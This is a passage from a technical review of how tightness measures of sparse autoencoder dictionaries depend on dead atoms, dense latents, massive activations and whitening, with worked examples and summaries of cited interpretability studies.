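U also depends on the encoder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, kept the dictionary, the activations and the set of active latents fixed, then recalculated the activations by non-negative least squares. The new activations had no larger reconstruction error than the encoder's, but using them to transfer features between sentences changed the model's answers by different amounts. Different activations can also give different values of U when the reconstruction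 is the same. Two identical atoms that share an activation of 1 equally contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 to U, but they contribute 1 if one of them takes all of it.

Duplicate atoms distort U less when they fire on different inputs. Suppose a dictionary splits a feature into ten nearly identical atoms, each active in a different context. S counts the direction ten times, but U gives it the same total weight as a single atom firing in all ten contexts. Usage weighting therefore removes some of the effect of dictionary size on the reading.

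### Dense latents and massive activations

A few latents can dominate U. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the dense latents they studied come in pairs with nearly opposite atoms, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Dorrell's theory explains the pairing. If data vary along a single line and the value is above its minimum more than half the time, the best non-negative code uses two latents with opposite atoms. Otherwise it uses one.

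A dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, with 64 latents active per token, has a B/A of 1 under both weightings if it is tight under both. Suppose two latents with opposite directions are added, and one or the other fires on 60% of tokens, with the same strength as the other latents. The unit-norm B/A rises to 1.28 and the usage-weighted B/A to about 23. The two latents never fire together, so their cross term is zero and U correctly describes their contribution to the reconstruction.

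Sun and colleagues have good evidence that dense latents reflect the activations. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other atoms had no such effect. The strong directions in U are therefore not just an accident of training. They also need not strongly affect the token scores. About 40% of the dense latents in that layer had a sizeable part of their encoder weights in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix, and some of these latents regulate how uncertain the model's predictions are.

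Massive activations cause a harder problem because the cross terms are essential. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models, where 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. Each dictionary reconstructed that direction jointly from 38 to 106 atoms, about 1% of the live ones, which they call tiles. Each tile points only partly along the dominant direction, and its remaining component can cancel against those of other tiles. In four models, they deleted only the remaining component of each of the 50 most important features, most of which were tiles in the badly affected models. This caused 88–100% of the damage of deleting the whole feature.

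U doesn't account for the cancellation. Suppose two tiles, (cos θ, sin θ) and (cos θ, −sin θ), always fire together with strength 1, and cos²θ = 0.1. Their sum has squared length 0.4, all of it along the first axis. But U has 0.2 along the first axis and 1.8 along the second, so its strongest direction is the second axis, where the reconstruction is always zero. Projecting the reconstruction's dominant direction, the first axis, out of U wouldn't help, because the spurious part lies along the second. Computing E[rrᵀ] directly avoids the error, and leaving out the tiles removes most of it.

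Tiles also make U unstable between training runs. Delisle and Tan found a matching atom in a second run for at most 2.6% of the tiles, compared with 44% to 68% of all live atoms. In GPT-2, adding a small penalty on activation size raised the share of the most important features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Another remedy, which works without that penalty, is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the output afterwards.

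In some models, the weights of the latents depend on the sample of text. If the usual activation strength is 1, a latent that fires only on the first of every 1,000 tokens, but at strength 100, has a mean square of 10, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary latent that fires on 1% of tokens. Leaving out the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so U could change completely, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

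### Dead features and the identity they add

A dead feature has a usage weight of zero but counts fully in the unit-norm operator S. If m dead atoms still point in random directions, they add roughly (m/d)I to S. This raises every eigenvalue by about the same amount and brings the ratio of the largest to the smallest closer to 1.

Suppose that 400 live atoms in 100 dimensions give S an eigenvalue of 7.5 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the other half. Then B/A is 15 and Φ is 1.77. Adding 1,200 dead atoms that form an exactly tight frame, without changing the live atoms, raises the eigenvalues to 19.5 and 12.5, so B/A falls to 1.56 and Φ to 1.05.

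Random atoms are only approximately tight, so a real draw hides less. With 1,200 random atoms, B/A comes to about 3.3 and Φ to 1.09. That is still close to the values for 1,600 random atoms, 2.8 and 1.06, so the dictionary would look almost random. For any live fraction f, the expected potential of the full dictionary is

Φ_all = 1 + f²(Φ_live − 1) + (1 − f)(d − 1)/n.

When 90% of a dictionary's atoms are dead, Φ_all exceeds 1 by only a hundredth as much as Φ_live does, because the live fraction f is squared. If the dead atoms are random, the formula can also be used to calculate Φ_live from a published Φ_all and dead fraction.

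This effect can hide the clearest case of looseness so far. Scaled to length 1, the 10,371 live atoms from the Llama attention output have an average eigenvalue of 2.53 over the whole space but at most 0.027 in the dead subspace, so their B/A is at least about 95. (The limit of 14 above is lower because it allows any lengths, including ones that favour the few atoms with the largest components in that subspace.) If the live atoms belong to a dictionary of 32,768 atoms and the rest are dead and random, the dead atoms add about 5.5 to every eigenvalue. The two averages become about 8.0 and 5.5, and the lower limit on B/A falls to 1.5.

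Removing dead atoms also changes the random baseline. If 70% of 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions are dead, removing them leaves 4,915 and raises the baseline B/A from 4.84 to about 29 and the baseline Φ from 1.14 to 1.47. If 90% are dead, the remaining 1,638 are too few to span the space, so B/A is infinite whatever the autoencoder has learned.

### Where dead atoms end up

The identity approximation assumes that dead atoms stay near an isotropic random start. With plain training, this is plausible for latents that hardly ever fired. An atom's reconstruction gradient is proportional to its latent's activation, so it is zero when the latent does not fire, and Vafaii and colleagues show that infrequent firing slows an atom's learning. If a latent fired often before it died, its atom may have moved far from its start.

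The starting directions need not be isotropic either. Wang and colleagues started their atoms inside the strongest principal directions of the activations, and an atom that died would stay in those directions. If the 1,200 dead atoms in the example above were spread evenly over the 50 strong directions, they would raise the eigenvalues there from 7.5 to 31.5 and add nothing elsewhere. B/A would rise from 15 to 63, making the dictionary look less tight. The effect is negligible in their own runs, because that initialisation left only four dead atoms on average.

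Resampling, a common remedy for dead atoms, deliberately changes their directions. For each dead latent, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) picks a random input, computes its reconstruction error, and scales that error to length 1 to make the new atom. It sets the encoder row to a tenth of the same vector and the encoder bias to zero. An atom that stays dead after this reset therefore points along a past error. If the errors in the example were spread evenly over the 50 weak directions, the eigenvalues there would rise to 24.5 and B/A would fall to 3.3, with the strong and weak directions swapped.

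An auxiliary loss moves the atoms of dead latents more gradually. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the dead latents that respond most strongly to predict what the live ones failed to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a version that selects the 256 dead latents with the highest encoder scores and gives the loss a weight of 1/32. The gradient of this loss changes both the encoder and decoder vectors of the selected latents, so training can move an atom towards the reconstruction errors while its latent is still dead. The loss doesn't move the atoms of dead latents that are never selected.

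Weight decay changes an atom's length but not its direction. A dead atom therefore shrinks exponentially unless training resets atoms to length 1 after every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, a dead atom has 0.25% of its original length after 200,000 steps, so it contributes almost nothing to the stored S. Scaling all atoms to length 1 would then restore its full contribution.

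We can test which of these applies to a given dictionary, because S is the sum of a live part and a dead part, and we can compute the eigenvalues of the dead part separately. If the dead part consists of m random atoms, its Φ should be close to 1 + (d − 1)/m. A clearly higher value would show that the dead atoms are concentrated along some directions, and the dead part's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would show which ones.

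### What counts as dead

Published dead fractions depend on how much data is checked. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial data, checks a million samples, and some of the latents it counts as dead do fire, but too rarely to show up in that many samples. A latent that fires on average once in a million independent tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in one million tokens, but less than one chance in 20,000 of not firing in ten million. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead counts a latent as dead if it never fires during a full pass through the training data.

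Countermeasures make a bigger difference. When *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) turned off the auxiliary loss, the dead fraction of a standard autoencoder rose from about zero to 61–83%, depending on the layer. Having the encoder score its inputs by cosines instead of inner products lowered those figures to 28–72%. On Gemma-2-2B, the same change cut the dead fraction from 54–69% to at most 0.1%.

| Source | Silent for | Countermeasure | Dead |
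|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | 10 million tokens | none | up to 90% |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 16 million latents | 10 million tokens | auxiliary loss and matched encoder start | 7% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 10 million activations | auxiliary loss | at most 3 of 16,384 |
| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | one training epoch | auxiliary loss | none at the end |

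*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also cites a dictionary by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. For dictionaries with almost no dead features, the unit-norm and live-only readings are nearly the same. The distinction matters most for dictionaries that are very wide, trained on attention outputs, or trained without countermeasures against dead features.

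### Reporting three values

A published B/A or Φ should come in three versions: one for all atoms at length 1, one for live atoms at length 1, and one weighted by usage. Each should be reported with a random baseline that has the same number of atoms and the same weights. The report should also give the window used to define "dead" for the live-only value, and the text sample for the usage-weighted value, including whether that sample contains first tokens.

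The next table applies this to the example with 400 live and 1,200 dead random atoms in 100 dimensions. The usage-weighted row is for the case where two live atoms form an opposite pair along one of the strong directions and have 100 times the mean squared activation of the others.

| Weighting | B/A | Random B/A | Φ | Random Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All atoms, length 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
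| Live atoms, length 1 | 15 | 9.0 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| Usage-weighted | 411 | about 110 | 12.6 | 6.6 |

Judged by the first row alone, the dictionary would look nearly random. Dead atoms cause the difference between the first two rows, and a single pair of dense latents causes the difference between the last two. About half of the usage-weighted Φ would remain even if the directions were random, because two atoms have most of the squared length expected along any one direction they share.

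## Whitening: when tightness is guaranteed in advance

Rescaling the atoms of a dictionary seldom makes it tight, but a change of coordinates always can. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix F changes the frame operator from S to FSFᵀ. If F is S^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric square root of S, the new operator is

S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I,

so the new vectors form a tight frame with A = B = 1. Casazza and colleagues give this one-line proof, which requires only that the original vectors span the space. Frame theorists call the result the canonical tight frame of the original set. A tightness test after this kind of whitening cannot fail, so passing it is no evidence about the vectors.

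Whitening can also create right angles. Two unit vectors at 60 degrees have a B/A of 3, and whitening them with their own frame operator makes them perpendicular. More generally, this whitening turns any d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions into an orthonormal basis, however much they overlapped.

The lengths of the whitened vectors still carry some information about the original set. The squared length of a whitened vector is wᵀS⁻¹w, the leverage of the original vector w. Scaling the whitened vectors to length 1 can therefore make them loose again, with a B/A of at most the largest leverage divided by the smallest. B/A after this scaling measures how unequal the leverages are, not how tight the original set was.

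### Whitening by another matrix

Whitening by a different positive definite matrix C is informative because the whitened B/A is 1 only if S is a multiple of C. The new frame operator is C^(−1/2) S C^(−1/2), and its largest and smallest eigenvalues are the maximum and minimum of xᵀSx / xᵀCx over all directions x. The table shows three cases with C = diag(100, 1).

| S | B/A | B/A after whitening by C |
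|---|---|---|
| diag(100, 1) | 100 | 1 |
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 100 |
| diag(1, 100) | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last row, S and C have the same eigenvalues but are as different as two matrices with those eigenvalues can be. Comparing how fast the two spectra decay, as Li and colleagues did for Gemma's atoms and activations, would not reveal the difference.

For a dictionary, the natural choice of C is the activation covariance. Whitening by C makes the covariance-matched random atoms described earlier isotropic. The ordinary random baseline then applies for any covariance, unless the original atoms have unit length.

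Another advantage of comparing S with C is that the result does not depend on the choice of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists the changes of coordinates that preserve common measures. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, effective rank and the participation ratio, but general linear maps do not. The same is true of B/A. Every invertible linear map preserves the comparison of S with C, because it changes both matrices in the same way.

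In some parts of a model, the coordinates are arbitrary. An attention head computes its attention weights from inner products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every inner product unchanged. (Rotary position encodings, which many current models use, reduce this freedom but don't remove it.) A dictionary for the keys could therefore have almost any B/A in an equivalent model, but its B/A relative to the key covariance would stay the same.

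### The causal inner product

The unembedding has a similar ambiguity. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ask what it means for a model to represent a concept as a direction. It could mean that "king" and "queen" differ along the same direction as "man" and "woman", that a linear readout can detect the concept, or that adding a vector to the hidden state changes only that concept. Comparing such directions by cosine requires an inner product, and the model's predictions don't determine one. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix and every final hidden state by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all the scores unchanged. Adding the same vector to every unembedding row also leaves the predictions unchanged.

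Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently. They call any such inner product causal. For example, language and gender can vary independently, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian cannot, because a word can't be switched to both languages.

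Finding one directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of two independent concepts are uncorrelated. They prove that a causal inner product γᵀMγ′, if one exists, must then satisfy

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D,

where γ is a token's unembedding row, the columns of G are the directions of d independent concepts, and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theory leaves D free. Park and colleagues set it to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

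Using this inner product is the same as multiplying the centred rows by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) and then using ordinary cosines. The frame operator of the centred rows is their covariance times the number of tokens, so this step whitens the rows by their own frame operator and makes them a tight frame by construction. For an untrained matrix with 32,000 random rows in 4,096 dimensions, it reduces B/A from about 4.5 to exactly 1.

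Even within the theory, the transformed rows are tight because D is set to the identity. For any other D, the equations imply that their B/A is the largest entry of D divided by the smallest. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing D, so a B/A of 1 reflects a convention.

Whitening the rows also moves unevenness to the hidden states instead of removing it. Suppose the rows have covariance diag(100, 1) and the hidden states vary equally in all directions. After the transformation, the rows are tight, but the hidden states have 100 times more variance in one direction than in the other. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the causal inner product, transforms both the rows and the hidden states because the predictions stay the same only if the hidden states change too.

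### Findings that whitening does not explain

Several results about concept directions hold in any coordinates. Park and colleagues prove that if all word pairs for a concept differ along one direction, the log-odds between the two words of a pair are linear in the hidden state, with that direction as the coefficients. They also prove that moving the hidden state along a matching direction changes the target concept without affecting independent ones. Both proofs use only products of unembedding rows with hidden states, which stay the same under any change of coordinates.

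Whether real word pairs share a direction is an empirical question. Whitening is an invertible linear map, so it cannot make non-parallel vectors parallel. In practice the differences between paired words are only roughly parallel, and their measured cosines depend on the coordinates.

By a further theorem, any causal inner product converts the direction that detects a concept into the direction that changes it. Word pairs alone should therefore be enough to construct a steering vector, and Park and colleagues report evidence for this in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. A tight set of rows would not guarantee that such a vector works.

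Near-perpendicular concept directions are much weaker evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Whitening also pushes the rows apart. If 32,000 whitened rows have equal lengths, their root-mean-square cosine is 0.0146, the lowest possible value.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory to categories such as animals and to hierarchies of categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the resulting right angles and polytopes (solids with flat faces) are trivial in high dimensions. Animal categories form a simplex, but so do random collections of unrelated words, because a few points in a high-dimensional space almost never lie in a common plane. The second paper also reports the same geometry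 in random, untrained unembeddings after whitening.

The size of a simplex may be more informative than its existence. A commenter on the forum post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reported repeating the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed simplices, but these were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Whitening does not force this difference, which could arise if related tokens share a direction.

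Comparisons with shuffled data can also reveal more than tightness. In slides on the 2025 work, Park and colleagues compared the cosines between concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, with the cosines of shuffled vectors. Assigning the same vectors to different concepts leaves S unchanged, so tightness can't explain a difference between the two sets of cosines.

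A match with the hierarchy could still arise without training. Suppose each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, and the token vectors are random. A category of 100 tokens and a subcategory containing 25 of them then have a cosine of about √(25/100) = 0.5 because they share tokens. A control that keeps the real categories but uses random token vectors would measure this effect.

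### Coordinates for whitened dictionaries

Whitening can also prepare activations for a sparse autoencoder. If C is the activation covariance, an atom v in whitened coordinates corresponds to C^(1/2)v in the original ones. A dictionary that is tight in whitened coordinates therefore has a frame operator proportional to C in the original coordinates. If C = diag(100, 1), the dictionary's B/A is 1 in whitened coordinates and 100 in the original ones.

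Scaling the original atoms to length 1 afterwards has an unpredictable effect on B/A. With the same C, the whitened atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) correspond to the original atoms (10, 0) and (0, 1), and scaling these to length 1 brings B/A back to 1. Rotating the whitened pair by 45 degrees keeps it tight, but the original atoms are then (7.07, 0.707) and (−7.07, 0.707), and their B/A is still 100 after scaling.

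Papers should report B/A for atoms mapped back to the original coordinates, where researchers measure other dictionaries for the same model and add atoms to activations. The whitened value is a useful second number because it compares S with C, but readers also need to know how C was estimated. A study that compares raw with whitened training must measure both dictionaries in the same coordinates.

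Tightness in whitened coordinates may also be less surprising than it looks. If a network's true features are uncorrelated, C is their variance-weighted frame operator, so whitening turns it into the identity. An autoencoder that recovered these features perfectly would therefore have a tight variance-weighted dictionary in whitened coordinates, whatever the network had learned.

### The stabilising constant and noisy directions

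Whitening divides each principal direction by its standard deviation. A direction with a millionth of the largest variance is amplified a thousand times more than the strongest one, even if it contains only rounding errors. To limit this, implementations usually divide by √(λ + ε) instead of √λ, where λ is the variance and ε is a small stabilising constant. The variance after whitening is then λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 where λ is far above ε, 1/2 where λ = ε, and close to zero where λ is far below ε. The whitened activations can therefore remain far from tight if ε is large.

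Estimating C from a finite sample has a similar effect. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) estimated C from 20,480 activations in 768 dimensions for Pythia-160M and from 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions for Gemma-2-2B. Even with independent, normally distributed samples and no stabilising constant, new activations whitened by these estimates would have a B/A of about 2.2 for Pythia-160M and 3.0 for Gemma-2-2B.

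Some low-variance directions carry useful information. Wang and colleagues found that restoring performance in the residual stream took nearly all of the principal directions. But whitening gives every direction the same weight, and Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that their autoencoders may have used capacity on noise. They propose combining whitening with denoising. Vafaii and colleagues instead divide the squared error in each coordinate by a learned estimate of that coordinate's error variance, so coordinates that are hard to reconstruct count for less.

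### What whitened training improved

Sarawatula and Klindt trained autoencoders on a middle layer of each model, with 16,384 or 65,536 atoms and several levels of sparsity. They count 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the settings they list give 20 such pairs, or 40 training runs. They evaluated the autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard test suite. The table gives the averages.

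| Measure | ReLU, raw | ReLU, whitened | Top-K, raw | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved model performance | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a property of the text. Scores rose by 7.15% for ReLU autoencoders and 7.30% for Top-K, while explained variance fell by 5.02% and 5.22%. The last two measures test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others. They rose by 54% and 372% for ReLU autoencoders but did not change significantly for Top-K. The large percentages partly reflect low starting points, since whitened ReLU autoencoders still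 scored below raw Top-K autoencoders on both measures.

Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the difference to Top-K's fixed number of active latents, which discards weak but informative activations. Another possible explanation is that whitening changes how sparse the ReLU autoencoders are. Along a direction with variance 100, a unit-length atom needs an activation of 10 to reconstruct one standard deviation, but only 1 after whitening. The sparsity penalty on such a strong feature is then ten times smaller. They used the same penalty coefficients with and without whitening, so the number of active latents could have changed, and none of the five measures includes it. The two large gains disappear with Top-K, which keeps that number fixed.

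The probing gain for Top-K needs a different explanation. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) point out in *Shaped SAEs* that a Top-K autoencoder can absorb linear maps before and after it into its own encoder and decoder. Sarawatula and Klindt undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss, so every whitened Top-K autoencoder has an ordinary equivalent with the same loss. Whitening can therefore affect the result only by changing how training proceeds, for example through the starting weights and step sizes, or through a constraint on atom lengths. The whitened autoencoders ended up with worse reconstruction loss, but their latents were better for probing.

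Sarawatula and Klindt argue that whitening makes the optimisation problem better conditioned. In a simulation that mixed two sparse sources into two-dimensional data, they tried more than a million pairs of directions and found that the sparsest solutions matched the true features better after whitening. But this simulation had as many sources as dimensions. In that case, whitening makes the directions of uncorrelated, equally strong sources perpendicular, which can't happen when features outnumber dimensions. Sarawatula and Klindt leave measuring conditioning on real activations to future work and report no frame bounds, so the study doesn't show that tighter dictionaries caused the gains.

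### Whitening compared with removing one direction

Delisle and Tan compared raw and whitened training for Top-K autoencoders with 64 active latents on four models. They also tested their own remedy, which removes the dominant direction before training and uses 63 latents plus one coefficient for that direction. The table shows the share of variance outside the dominant direction that each autoencoder failed to explain, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives a lower bound on B/A for the whitened activations, calculated from the reported errors and the stabilising constant, which was a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue.

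| Model | Raw | Whitened | Dominant direction removed | B/A after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | at least 3.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% | at least 5.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% | at least 290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% | at least 1.8 |

Whitening made a large difference only in Qwen, and removing one direction helped almost as much. This is because one direction has about 99.9% of the variance in Qwen, and the stabilising constant is roughly 290 times the average variance of the others. Whitening therefore shrank the dominant direction but left most of the others nearly as uneven as before. The activations were still far from tight, so tightness can't explain the improvement.

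Whitening raised the total unexplained variance in all four models, by between 5% and 142%. This is expected if the training loss is computed in whitened coordinates, where an error along the dominant direction adds relatively little to the loss. Using the whitened autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the raw one's lowered the language model's own loss by 0.04 in Qwen, raised it by 0.02 in GPT-2, and changed it by less than 0.01 in the other two models.

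A single direction may also account for some of Sarawatula and Klindt's gains. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction contains 93% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-160M and 78% in that of Gemma-2-2B, the two models Sarawatula and Klindt used. Running SAEBench on autoencoders trained with only that direction removed would show how much of the probing gain depends on full whitening.

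Noroozi and colleagues learn the linear map during training. Their autoencoder uses the same unit-length atoms for encoding and decoding, with one learned matrix before them and another after. They describe the first matrix as a learnable whitening step, though the training loss doesn't require it to whiten. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, removing both matrices significantly lowered probing accuracy. However, without the matrices the encoder and decoder directions must be identical, and that restriction, rather than the lack of whitening, could have caused the drop.

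In another experiment, Noroozi and colleagues made the activations less tight. They ranked the 2,304 directions at each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B by their average effect on the model's final layer and deleted the weakest ones. Deletion makes B/A infinite, yet probes on individual activation coordinates did better on SAEBench at both layers, whether 512 or 1,536 directions were deleted. On a broader set of 113 probing tasks, accuracy was about the same at one layer and slightly higher at the other.
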